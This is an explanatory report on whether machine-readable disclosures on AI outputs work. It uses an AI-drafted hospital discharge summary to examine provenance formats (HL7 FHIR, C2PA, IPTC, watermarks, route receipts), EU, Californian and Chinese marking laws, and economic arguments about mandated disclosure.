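# Machine-readable safety disclosures on AI outputs: do they work?

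## What a machine-readable disclosure on an AI output is

A machine-readable disclosure is a statement about a product or an AI output in a fixed format that software can read without interpreting prose. On an AI output such as a text, an image or an entry in a medical record, it may be a single code meaning that AI was involved, or a full record that gives the model and its version, the material the model worked from, the results of automatic filters, known limits and the name of the person who checked the result. Safety metadata are the entries that bear on risk. Provenance is the wider record of where an output came from, what made it and how it has changed since. Developers attach such data in several technical formats, and some laws now require it. Whether the data help anyone make better decisions depends on who reads them and for what purpose.

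### A discharge note as an example

When a patient leaves hospital, a physician writes a discharge summary for the doctors who take over the patient's care. Some hospitals now have AI systems draft it. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) tested one such tool at the university medical centre in Groningen in the Netherlands. The tool comes from Epic, which supplies the hospital's electronic record system, and in April 2025 it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epic chose the model and wrote its standing instructions (the prompt), which it keeps confidential. The tool drew on demographic data, the patient's problem list, coded clinical events and clinicians' notes. It received laboratory results, vital signs and imaging findings only if someone had written them in a note. In routine use, clinicians must review and edit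 the draft.

None of this has to appear in the finished letter. A structured disclosure could record it in a few fields. The fields below largely follow *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide to recording AI use in patient data. The guide comes from HL7, a standards body for health information, and FHIR is HL7's format for exchanging records. The entries for checks and review are invented; the others fit the Groningen tool.

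| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| AI involvement | AI draft, edited by a physician |
| System and model | Epic Drafted Hospital Course, running GPT-4o |
| Inputs | Demographic data, problem list, coded events, clinical notes; no separate laboratory data |
| Prompt | Vendor's standard template, text confidential |
| Automatic checks | Medications compared with source notes: one mismatch |
| Human review | Attending physician, 14:10 on day of discharge; two sentences changed |

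In a 2025 pilot at a Stanford hospital unit, physicians commented on 100 AI drafts of discharge summaries and found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in 2, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes one omission. The draft recorded a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course and that the oral drugs were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. A physician rated the draft as likely to cause moderate harm, though independent reviewers later judged that it posed no risk.

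Suppose the hospital physician missed a similar gap. The family doctor would receive a fluent letter with no sign that anything was missing, and HL7's basic code for AI involvement would not reveal the gap. *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025), a blog post by a participant in the HL7 project, distinguishes data that an AI created entirely, data that an AI suggested and a human approved, and data that a human produced with some AI help. The basic code is the same for all three. An entry for a failed medication check would be far more useful to the family doctor, if the hospital's software ran such a check.

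### Disclosures, model cards and labels

A disclosure on one output differs from a document about a whole model, though people often confuse the two. A model card, for example, covers a whole model's purpose, training data, tests and limits. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) publishes a model card format with entries for purpose, version, performance and intended use. The HL7 guide lets the record of a single output point to such a card but keeps the two separate.

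In the Groningen study, Mehri and colleagues had two clinicians judge each of 292 AI summaries without knowing who or what had written it. Both clinicians trusted the AI summary in 85.3% of cases and both rejected it in 3.1%. For the physicians' own summaries, both expressed trust in 95.5% of cases. A model card could usefully report those figures, but they would be the same for every note the tool produced, so a doctor reading one note could not tell from them whether it belonged to the 3.1%. Only data about that note, such as a missing input or a failed check, could help the doctor tell.

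A label is a notice that a person can see, such as a banner over a video or a line at the foot of a letter. Marking means putting a machine-readable sign of AI origin into the output, which a platform may or may not turn into a label. NTIA's *AI Output Disclosures* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, states that a platform can label content only if something has first established where the content came from. That information may come from the uploader's own declaration, signed metadata, or a watermark. One form of signed metadata is a C2PA manifest, a block of provenance data in the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Companies present these manifests to users as Content Credentials. A watermark is a signal embedded in the content itself, which a matching detector can find. Usage of these terms varies; HL7, for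 example, calls its AI code a "label" even though no person need ever see it.

People disagree about whether patients should see a label on an AI-drafted summary. *Response to Sun and Colleagues* rejects a proposal to notify them, arguing that harm and bias do not arise once a clinician has edited the draft, so notification protects nobody's autonomy. This argument does not address whether a hospital should keep a machine-readable record for its own staff. Its premise that editing removes the harm is also hard to check without a record of what the clinicians edited.

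### What the disclosure is for, and who reads it

The most obvious purpose of a disclosure is to help downstream users make better decisions. A downstream user is any person or program that receives an output after it leaves the system that made it. For the discharge note, these users are the family doctor, the pharmacist and the software that imports the medication list. *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025), a post on the draft HL7 guide, describes the aim as helping such users judge whether AI-derived data are reliable, appropriate or in need of further review. A successful disclosure leads the doctor to phone the hospital about the antibiotics, or the pharmacy's software to hold the entry until someone has confirmed it. It also must not lead them to query or hold notes that are sound.

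Auditors, whether from a hospital's quality team, a regulator or an outside organization, look at thousands of records together rather than treating individual patients. With the fields above, they could compare how heavily physicians edited drafts from successive model versions, or find a ward where physicians approved nearly every draft unchanged. A few missing disclosures would matter little, but a systematic gap, such as one department whose software never records the reviewer, could badly mislead an auditor.

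Disclosures can also support incident tracing, which means working back from a harm to the system, version and inputs behind it, and forward to other outputs with the same fault. The reader is an investigator, who may arrive months later. NTIA lists reporting incidents and holding developers, deployers and users responsible among the benefits of provenance. Structured data should save the most labour in the forward search. The Groningen hospital discharged 1,065 patients in one week of April 2025. If a faulty model version had drafted some of their discharge summaries, staff could use a version field to retrieve the affected ones with one query. Without that field, they would have to reconstruct the list from system logs or reread the letters.

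A disclosure can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. Family doctors might ignore the version number on every letter they receive, but that number could still be the most valuable field in the record during an investigation.

### Four steps between writing and effect

A disclosure changes a decision only if four steps succeed, each of which can fail on its own: the system producing the output writes the disclosure correctly, the disclosure survives copying and processing, a person or program reads it, and that reader acts on it.

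Accurate entries depend on whoever holds the facts. A hospital in Groningen's position cannot fill in the prompt field, because the vendor keeps the prompt secret. A standard format also does not make an entry true. HL7 describes the entries as declarations by the producing system, and its guide provides no way to detect AI use that a system fails to declare.

A disclosure may not survive copying, because metadata is usually stored separately from the text it describes. If a receptionist pastes two paragraphs of the discharge note into a new letter, the metadata is lost. Signed metadata on images has the same weakness. NTIA points out that the signature does not alter the content, so anyone can reproduce the content without it. A watermark does travel with the content, but a detector may return only a statistical score, especially for text. Disclosures can also be lost when data moves between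 formats. The HL7 guide applies to records in FHIR and does not yet support two other HL7 standards that hospitals may use to exchange the same data.

Receiving software may read only part of a disclosure. HL7 requires it to recognise the AI code but not to use the detailed record, which the producing system does not have to create. In its guide, HL7 therefore warns developers not to treat a missing record as evidence that no AI was involved. To act on a disclosure, a reader needs something worthwhile to do and the time to do it. "One medication mismatch" at the top of a letter is easier to act on than "AI-assisted", which suggests no particular step.

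The losses multiply. Take some invented figures: systems write the disclosure correctly on 90% of outputs, 50% of those disclosures survive, downstream users read 60% of the survivors, and they act on 20% of the ones they read. Then

0.90 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.054

so the disclosure mattered for 5.4% of outputs. Out of 1,000 discharge notes, 900 start with a correct disclosure, 450 still have it on arrival, 270 have a reader who looks at it, and 54 lead somebody to do something differently.

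Because the result is the product of the rates at each step, it can't exceed the lowest of them. If companies wrote every disclosure they should, that alone would raise the result from 5.4% to only 6%. If every written disclosure survived, the result would be 10.8%. It would be 9% if every surviving disclosure were read, and 27% if every one that was read were acted on. A regulator who checks only whether companies write their disclosures could therefore report near-total compliance even when the disclosures have almost no effect.

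Each percentage applies only to the outputs left after the previous step, so a survey finding that 60% of doctors "read AI disclosures" can't be used as the third percentage if many of them never receive one. The target for the last step should be action on the outputs that need it, not on every output. Physicians in the Stanford pilot rated 88 of the 100 drafts as having no potential for harm, so a doctor who investigated every AI-drafted letter would spend most of that effort on sound ones. Incident tracing involves fewer steps. The investigator goes looking for the record, so everyday reading habits hardly matter, and in the invented example the record is still there for 45% of outputs (0.90 × 0.50). That figure assumes that records are lost at random. If somebody strips the data on purpose, the losses will tend to fall on the outputs that an investigator most wants to trace.

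### When a disclosure is boilerplate

Critics of disclosure rules often dismiss the resulting disclosures as boilerplate. To make that claim testable, this report defines boilerplate as text or fields whose content does not vary with the risk, or that nobody uses. Researchers can test for variation by comparing disclosures on outputs of known high and low risk. They can test for use by examining access logs, or by removing the field for some readers and seeing whether any decision changes.

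Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, analysed 75,991 annual reports that US companies filed between 1996 and 2013. They classed a four-word phrase as boilerplate if it was extremely common across all firms that year, and an eight-word phrase as "sticky" if the firm had carried it over from its own previous report. In the median report, sentences with boilerplate phrases contained 29% of the words, and sentences with sticky phrases contained 67%. Firms for which a new requirement was potentially less relevant often responded with text especially high in both. This is consistent with companies meeting a disclosure duty by filling space, but the study did not measure whether investors found the text useful.

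Repetition alone is a poor test, however. Anne Tucker, Susan Navarro Smelcer and Yusen Xia examined more than 23,000 mutual fund filings and report in *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that funds reuse roughly 80% of their language on strategy and risk from year to year. But the funds that changed their wording most also showed the largest shifts in their holdings, so a reader who watched for changes would have learned something. A model version field works the same way. It can be identical on ten thousand discharge notes and still pass the test, provided that it changes when the model does, since a new model may bring new risks.

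Generic warnings are less useful. A US securities rule, as published by FindLaw, discourages companies from presenting risks that "could apply generically to any registrant". In medicine, JUCM, an urgent care journal, criticises disclaimers that appear on every chart however complex the case. The Cumming School of Medicine's *Suggested Patient Consent Script and Documentation Statement* offers wording for notes that clinicians make with an AI scribe, software that drafts a note from the visit, and advises them to adapt it to local circumstances. If a clinic pasted the same version into every note, the wording would be true of the clinic but would tell readers nothing about the particular note they were reading.

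Some structured fields can also be uninformative because they have the same value on nearly every record. Groningen's clinicians must review every draft in routine use, so a yes-or-no field for human review would be "yes" on every note, however long the physician spent on it. A count of changed sentences would at least vary between notes. The AI code itself could become uninformative too, because HL7 defines AI broadly enough to include any computer-based logic that might affect confidence in the data downstream. If hospitals apply the code on that basis, it may end up on most of the record.

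### Older disclosures that offer a comparison

HL7's guide still has trial status, and direct evidence on AI outputs is also recent in other fields. Much of what researchers know about whether disclosures work comes from products with a longer history.

A safety data sheet is the standard 16-section document on hazards and handling that suppliers send to workplaces with a chemical. It is a fair comparison for disclosures on AI outputs because the supplier knows what the chemical contains, the user usually cannot test for it, and the sheet has to pass through several hands before it reaches the person at risk.

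A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Other programs often read it, and one of its main uses is finding every product that contains a newly discovered flaw, a search that closely resembles the forward search in incident tracing.

Mandatory labels, such as nutrition panels on food and energy ratings on appliances, give buyers a few standard facts when they are choosing a product. Researchers have had decades to measure whether buyers and manufacturers then behave differently, so these labels provide unusually good evidence about whether readers act on a disclosure, at least when the readers are people.

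## The formats in use and the laws that require them

C2PA is the main standard for signed provenance data on images, video and audio. Adobe and Microsoft led the initiative behind it, and in 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI announced support within about a week of each other, according to the Australian Computer Society. HL7's format for health records and the filter ratings that AI companies return to developers have separate origins and hold different information.

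### How a C2PA manifest works

Suppose a company's image generator produces a picture of a flooded street. The company's software first writes assertions, which are individual statements about the picture, such as that a generative model created it, when, and with which program. One assertion binds the manifest to the file by recording a hash, a short number computed from all the file's bytes except those set aside for the manifest. Changing even one of the hashed bytes produces a completely different number.

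The software then creates a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each. Finally, the company signs the claim with a private key and includes a certificate that identifies the company as the signer.

To check the manifest, a program verifies the signature and checks whether the certificate comes from a trusted issuer. It recomputes the hash of each assertion and compares it with the one in the claim, then recomputes the hash of the picture and compares it with the one in the binding. If somebody changed "generative model" to "camera", the hash of that assertion would no longer match. If they also altered the claim to fit, the signature would fail, and if they moved the whole manifest to another picture, the binding would fail. When editing software that supports C2PA crops the picture, it writes a new manifest and keeps the old one inside it, so a reader can follow the picture's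 history.

A successful check shows that the holder of the key made these statements about exactly this file, but not that the statements are true. Alterations are detectable, but anyone can delete the manifest, and the picture will then look like one that never had a manifest. The United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, therefore overstates the protection when it calls Content Credentials "tamperproof".

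### The IPTC field, and how a watermark can recover lost metadata

IPTC, the news industry's standards body, maintains a much simpler format. Its Digital Source Type field holds one code from a fixed list, so software only has to compare one string. The code "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" means that a trained model generated the image, "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" means that a trained model generated only part of it, and "digitalCapture" means that a camera took it. In a statement quoted by Truepic, an image-authentication company, Meta said it was building tools that read the AI information in both the C2PA and IPTC standards to label images from other companies' generators.

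The IPTC field has no signature of its own, so anyone with a metadata editor can change it. C2PA uses the same list of codes inside its assertions, where a signature makes changes detectable.

Both kinds of metadata disappear if a platform strips them on upload. A watermark can still lead back to the manifest if, when the company makes the picture, it stores a copy of the manifest in a database under an identifier and embeds that identifier in the pixels. The watermark only has to hold the identifier, and 64 bits are enough for about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ identifiers, whereas a manifest runs to thousands of bytes. Someone who later finds the picture without its metadata can run the detector, read the identifier and retrieve the manifest from the database.

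The retrieved manifest is weaker evidence than an attached one. The platform has probably compressed the picture, so the picture's hash no longer matches the one recorded in the manifest, and the reader has to judge whether the two belong together in some other way, such as by comparing the picture with a stored thumbnail. A forger could also copy the watermark onto a different picture. Retrieval fails if the company has closed its database or the reader does not know whose detector to try.

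### AI Transparency on FHIR

FHIR divides a patient's record into units called resources, such as one laboratory result or one document. HL7's guide requires software to put the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted") on every resource that AI has influenced, even if the AI supplied only one element. The code is in the same place in every type of resource, so a receiving program can find it without a second query. Software can also label single elements. If a physician wrote a report and AI supplied only the diagnosis code, both the report and the diagnosis code would have the AIAST label. HL7 has a separate code for dictation, which the guide does not cover, although dictation software may use AI.

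In the Groningen example, the discharge note's basic label could look like this. This version is simplified; a real file would also identify the code list that AIAST belongs to.

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Composition",
  "id": "discharge-note",
  "meta": {
    "security": [
      { "code": "AIAST", "display": "Artificial Intelligence asserted" }
    ]
  },
  "title": "Discharge summary"
}
```

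Further detail goes into a separate, optional resource called Provenance, which the producing system may create if a hospital policy, a regulation or another guide calls for it. With invented times, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Provenance",
  "target": [{ "reference": "Composition/discharge-note" }],
  "occurredDateTime": "2025-04-15T13:52:00+02:00",
  "recorded": "2025-04-15T14:10:00+02:00",
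  "reason": [{ "coding": [{ "code": "AIAST" }] }],
  "agent": [
    { "type": { "text": "author" },
      "who": { "reference": "Device/drafting-tool" } },
    { "type": { "text": "verifier" },
      "who": { "reference": "Practitioner/attending-physician" } }
  ],
  "entity": [
    { "role": "derivation",
      "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/prompt" } },
    { "role": "source",
      "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/clinical-notes" } }
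  ]
}
```

The target is the note. The two agents are the drafting tool and the physician who checked the draft, and the entities are the prompt and the clinical notes that the model received. The tool's entry links to another resource that lists the tool's name, manufacturer and version, and that resource links to a model card if one exists.

Two facts from the original example have no obvious place here: the mismatch the medication check found and the number of sentences the physician changed. HL7's list of details worth recording covers the model, the model card, the inputs and human oversight, but not the results of automatic checks or a confidence score. The verifier entry can show that the attending physician reviewed the note, but not how closely.

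To find these details, the family doctor's software searches for Provenance resources that point to the note and have AIAST as their reason. An empty result could mean that nobody used AI, that the hospital used it without recording the details, or that the details are on a server the doctor's software cannot search. HL7 makes the AIAST label, rather than the Provenance record, the authoritative sign of AI use. But a missing label rules out AI only if the sending system follows the guide, and the HL7 draft of January 2026 explicitly leaves it to others to decide who must report AI use.

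### Filter ratings and route receipts

Some model APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software calls a model, already return safety metadata for individual outputs. Google's 2025 documentation for its Gemini API listed ratings in four categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Each rating gave the probability that the content was unsafe, on a four-step scale from negligible to high. This is different from severity, since a sentence can almost certainly be harassment and still be mild. Microsoft's filter for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud rated the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. The API response also showed whether the filter had blocked anything.

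These ratings would have done little to help the patient in the Stanford pilot whose draft left out a completed course of antibiotics. The draft would presumably have been rated safe in every category, because none of the categories concerns accuracy. Microsoft has also offered a check for "groundedness", which looks for statements that the source documents do not support. It might catch invented content but would probably miss an omission. The ratings go to the developer whose software called the model, and the family doctor sees them only if that developer passes them on.

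The developer may not know which model answered, either. A name such as "latest" can point to a new version from one day to the next, and an overloaded provider may send a request to a backup model. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes a "route receipt" for each answer, a short structured record of how the provider handled the request. Its ten required fields include the time, whether the model name was tied to a fixed version, whether a backup model was used, whether a safety filter intervened and which details the provider has withheld. If a filter intervened, optional fields give the category and whether the system blocked, masked, rewrote or refused the content.

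The fields for backups and safety filters must have a value, and the permitted values include "none", "unknown" and "redacted". This solves the problem of the missing Provenance record, because a reader can tell an answer that no filter touched from one whose filter information nobody kept. Unfortunately, the name of the model that actually answered is optional, though an investigator looking for every output from a faulty version would need it more than most of the required fields.

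Schmalbach compared the public documentation of eight AI platforms and serving tools as it stood on 29 April 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic reported which class of service had handled a request, and Amazon Bedrock returned the name of the model that its automatic router had chosen. None of the eight offered a route receipt, a complete record that could be passed along with the answer. Schmalbach did not measure how often providers switch models or use backups, and the main worked example, in which a contract summary goes wrong after a model name starts pointing to a newer version, is fictional. Route receipts are therefore a plausible design, but nobody has yet tested them against real incidents.

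### The European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark outputs in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that AI generated or altered the content. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Since that date, providers of older systems have also risked fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

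The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* summarises the exceptions to this duty. Providers need not mark source code, very short strings or the results of standard editing, and some business-to-business and industrial uses have a narrow exemption. Outputs that pass only between machines, with no human exposure, are also exempt. This last exception is a problem for anyone who hopes software will check disclosures more reliably than people do, because an AI system that sends its results straight to another program may not have to mark them.

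Groningen is in the EU, and Epic's discharge drafts are AI-generated text for human readers, so Article 50(2) would seem to apply to them unless they fall under the business-to-business exemption. The separate duty on deployers to label text visibly would not apply, because it concerns text published to inform the public.

The Act does not prescribe a marking technique, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, sets out techniques for companies that sign it. Where a file can hold metadata, signatories generally commit to adding both an imperceptible watermark and signed, time-stamped metadata that records whether AI generated or manipulated the content. Text pasted into an email or a web page cannot hold metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens (the units in which models process text), or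 roughly 150 English words, needs no watermark.

A text watermark usually biases the model's choice of words towards a pattern that a detector with the right key can recognise statistically. The pattern is fainter in short texts, and editing weakens it, so a physician's careful review of a discharge note would tend to damage the mark. The Code also allows signatories to restrict detectors for such text to verified experts, which could exclude the family doctor. Text watermarks are nonetheless coming into use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark its Claude models' text.

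The Code never mentions C2PA, but IPTC (2026) considers it the only technology that meets the requirements for signed metadata. IPTC also points to a commitment that requires signatories to keep existing metadata marks, where technically feasible, when marked content is used as input to their AI systems.

Anyone who wants to check an unknown image for watermarks currently has to try each company's detector in turn. Signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) lists the ways they can do this, including a shared detector and a readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use.

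Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means, and the European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information. As of 18 November 2026, the Commission listed 103 signatories for the marking section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, was not on the list.

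The European Commission approved the content of its guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026. They explain whom the duties cover and how the exceptions work. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) said the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready. The duties applied from August regardless. By 5 November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described the text as adopted and offered it in 23 languages.

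Technical standards are further behind. On the day the grace period ended, the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix) reported in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) that the EU was still drafting a common marking standard and detailed rules for making detectors work together. Companies therefore have to comply before they know exactly what the standard will require.

In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) objects to the whole approach, arguing that a provider can fully satisfy Article 50(2) while a person who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The law partly addresses this by requiring organisations that publish deepfakes to label them visibly, even if they carry a hidden mark. But people who share images privately have no such duty, so the recipient in Ball's example still learns nothing unless the chat app reads the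 mark and displays a label.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, Senate Bill 942, applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Legislators passed it in 2024 and later moved its start date to 2 August 2026. It covers images, video and audio but not text, so it would not apply to a discharge note. Its requirements are more specific than the EU rule's. Providers must include a hidden ("latent") disclosure that gives, directly or through a link to a permanent web page, the provider's name, the AI system's name and version, the time of creation or alteration, and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free detection tool.

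Under later provisions, starting in January 2027, large online platforms must check for provenance data in widely adopted formats and let users see it, and they may not knowingly remove it. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must give buyers the option to embed provenance data in what they record.

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. The standard defines a metadata entry called "AIGC" with seven fields:

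| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | Whether the content is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the service that generated it |
| ProduceID | That service's number for the content |
| ReservedCode1 | Space for the producer's security data, such as an integrity check |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform that distributes it |
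| PropagateID | The platform's number for the content |
| ReservedCode2 | Space for the platform's security data |

The three values of the first field follow from duties on platforms. A platform that finds the producer's metadata must tell users that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no metadata but the uploader declares AI use, it marks the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform itself detects signs of AI, it marks the content as "suspected". China requires platforms to read the disclosure and turn it into a visible label, which Article 50(2) does not. The standard also records uncertainty about origin, which a yes-or-no mark cannot do.

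### Do the general laws require safety content?

The table compares the formats and laws by the facts they cover. In the HL7 row, "required" means required of systems that follow the guide, which is not a law. For route receipts, it means required only by Schmalbach's proposed format.

| Format or law | AI origin | System and version | Identifier for the output | Filter or check results | Human review |
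|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA manifest | Yes | Optional | Yes | Possible as an added assertion | Possible as an added assertion |
| IPTC Digital Source Type | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| HL7 guide | Required | Optional | Yes | No | Optional |
| Model API filter ratings | Implied | Outside the ratings | Outside the ratings | Yes, for harmful content | No |
| Route receipt | Implied | Optional | Required | Required, for filter intervention | No |
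| EU Article 50(2) and Code | Required | Optional | Optional | No | No |
| California | Implied by system name | Required | Required | No | No |
| China | Required | Name or code of service only | Required | No | No |

The last three rows largely support the view that general laws require disclosure of origin and leave safety information optional. None of the three requires the output to include filter results, confidence, known limits or a record of human review. In the EU, even the model's name is optional. The Code encourages signatories to add more detailed information about origin, excluding details that are sensitive for privacy or business reasons.

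California's version number is an exception, since it becomes relevant to risk once someone discovers that the version is faulty. An investigator could then use the number to find other affected images. The Chinese identifiers could serve a similar purpose less directly, because the investigator would have to ask the producer which model made a given item, and the producer would need to have kept that record.

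EU law exempts deployers from labelling AI-generated text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed the substance and someone holds editorial responsibility. According to Freshfields, the Code asks these deployers to document who is responsible and how review works in general, but expressly does not ask them to record each review. A reader therefore cannot tell from an unlabelled article whether a person wrote it or approved text written by an AI.

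Two arguments for keeping safety content optional are that detailed filter results could help people get around the filters and that companies want to protect their methods. Schmalbach's answer is to give each audience a different view of the same record, with coarse categories for users and the fullest version for auditors. Legislators could adopt that approach, but they would first need an agreed set of safety fields, and the formats in the table do not share one.

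Rules for particular sectors require more disclosure. US regulations required certified health software to show 31 source attributes for predictive tools from January 2025, including facts about testing and known limits. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to tell deployers about accuracy, risks and human oversight. The first of these duties will apply from December 2027. Both sets of rules require information about the system as a whole, so the family doctor would not learn from these disclosures that the medication check on this note had failed.

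## Theory: when disclosure should change what people and software do

Because the general laws leave safety information optional, companies mostly decide whether to supply it. An economic result called unravelling suggests that good companies will do so even when no law requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each derived this result in 1981.

### Why good sellers should disclose, and why AI providers may not

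Suppose five companies sell tools that draft discharge notes. Their quality scores are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and a hospital will pay each company an amount equal to the score it expects. If no company publishes its score, the hospital offers each of them the average, 30. That is less than the companies at 40 and 50 would get by publishing, so they publish. The hospital now knows that a silent company scores 10, 20 or 30, and offers 20. The company at 30 therefore publishes too. The offer to the remaining two falls to 15, so the company at 20 publishes. Only the company at 10 stays silent, and the hospital can infer its score.

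Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) give two conditions for this result: buyers know that sellers always have the information, and disclosure costs nothing. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* adds a third, that anti-fraud law must be strong enough to keep sellers truthful. All three are doubtful for AI outputs.

Truthfulness is the hardest to secure. A hospital cannot easily check a claimed error rate, because clinicians would have to compare many drafts with patients' records. If the company scoring 10 can safely claim 50, the hospital has no reason to believe an honest claim of 50 and goes back to offering everyone 30.

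The cost of disclosing can stop this process partway. If publishing a score costs 6 in the same units, the company at 20 would keep 14 after disclosing, less than the 15 it gets by staying silent. The two worst companies then both stay silent, and the hospital cannot tell them apart. For an AI provider, the costs include running the tests, building the software and revealing details that competitors could copy.

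Buyers also have to notice that a disclosure is missing and interpret its absence correctly. A family doctor does not know which fields a discharge letter could have contained, and many readers assume an unlabelled item is genuine. Even a doctor who noticed that the prompt field was missing could not infer much from it, since the hospital may not know the prompt either.

Finally, the argument assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. Bond and Zeng (2018) argue in *Silence is Safest* that a sender who is unsure what the audience prefers may do best to say nothing. Any hospital would welcome a low error rate, but learning that AI drafted a letter may put off some patients and leave others indifferent. Silence can even be a sign of quality. Bond and Zeng cite research in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while restaurants rated somewhat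 lower disclosed theirs to stand out from worse ones.

A legal mandate takes away the option of staying silent, but it does not ensure that the claims are true or that anyone reads them.

### The action cycle

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compares eight US disclosure policies to find out why only some change behaviour. It describes a successful policy as an "action cycle" in which a company discloses something, users change what they do in response, and the company notices the change and improves its product or practices. The cycle goes further than the four steps from writing to action, which end when a reader does something differently.

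Fung and colleagues call information "embedded" once people routinely use it to make decisions. Whether this happens depends on whether users find the information valuable, whether it fits how they already decide, and whether they understand it. Los Angeles County makes restaurants post a hygiene grade from A to C in the window. Diners see the grade when choosing where to eat and know from school what it means. But a clear grade would have little value in a town with only one restaurant.

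A failed medication check on the discharge note is valuable if the family doctor can phone the hospital about it. It fits the doctor's routine if the software shows it beside the drug while the doctor updates the medication list, but not if the doctor has to open a separate record. It is easy to understand if it names the drug and the discrepancy.

The second half of the cycle, in which disclosers respond to what users do, may be harder for AI. A doctor's call about one antibiotic reaches the ward, but the company that wrote the model's instructions may never hear of it. Fung and colleagues rated only two of the eight policies they studied, restaurant grades and corporate financial reports, as highly embedded in the decisions of both users and disclosers.

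They also found that a disclosure can work even if few ordinary people read it. Few mortgage applicants looked at data on banks' lending, but community groups and regulators used the data to press banks to lend more fairly. When a law made chief executives sign their companies' reports on toxic emissions, some said that this forced them to focus on total emissions for the first time. A vendor that has to count its failed medication checks might likewise fix the cause even if no doctor ever reads the count.

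### The case that mandates usually fail

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred disclosure mandates in the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, reviewed research on whether mandates work, and concluded that the mandates regularly fail. They argue that success depends on too many unlikely steps. Legislators have to choose the right facts, companies have to collect and present them well, and readers have to find, understand and use them.

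Ben-Shahar and Schneider distinguish two problems of quantity. Overload occurs when a single disclosure contains more than a person can take in. Accumulation occurs because people must divide their attention among all the disclosures they receive and everything else they have to do. Legislators tend to overlook accumulation because they consider one disclosure at a time. Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book, reports that they counted 49 disclosure documents at a typical mortgage closing. Many people also don't want to make the decisions that disclosures are meant to inform, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider think these people usually look for advice rather than data.

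A disclosure can harm the people it is meant to protect by giving whoever makes it a legal defence. Courts sometimes strike down an oppressive contract term because the seller hid it, but a seller who provided the required disclosure form can argue that they hid nothing. A hospital that stamped "AI-assisted, please verify" on every letter might try a similar defence after an error.

Ben-Shahar (2014) concludes in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) are more careful. They accept that the Los Angeles grades seem to have influenced diners and improved hygiene, and that not every disclosure must fail. But they expect simple disclosures to grow, because legislators respond to each new problem by adding another item.

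Bubb accepts much of this critique but rejects a general presumption against disclosure, and wants researchers to test which disclosures work. He also points out that some disclosures push people in one direction rather than inform them. In survey data he analysed, 41.5% of smokers underestimated the risk of dying from smoking. A frightening picture that raised everyone's estimate would correct those smokers but make the other 58.5% less accurate. A general "AI-generated" label could have the same drawback if it simply lowers trust, because it would help readers who trusted the output too much but mislead the rest.

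### Can software do the reading?

The obvious reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is that people no longer need to read the data, because software can read it for them. Sunstein (2011), in *Informing Consumers through Smart Disclosure*, made this case to US agencies while he headed the White House office that reviews regulations. He recommended releasing complex data in standardised, machine-readable formats so that other companies could build tools such as price-comparison sites. This addresses overload and accumulation, because a program can process fifty fields on each of ten thousand discharge notes.

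The program still needs a rule for what to do with each value. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 3.0* (2013) describes shoppers entering their preferences into such a tool, which then recommends a product. Someone looking for a flight supplies the rule by asking for the cheapest one before noon. A value like "medication mismatch: 1" comes with no such request, so somebody has to decide whether the pharmacy's software should block the prescription, show a warning, log the mismatch or ignore it. They also have to decide what the software does when the value is "unknown" or the field is missing.

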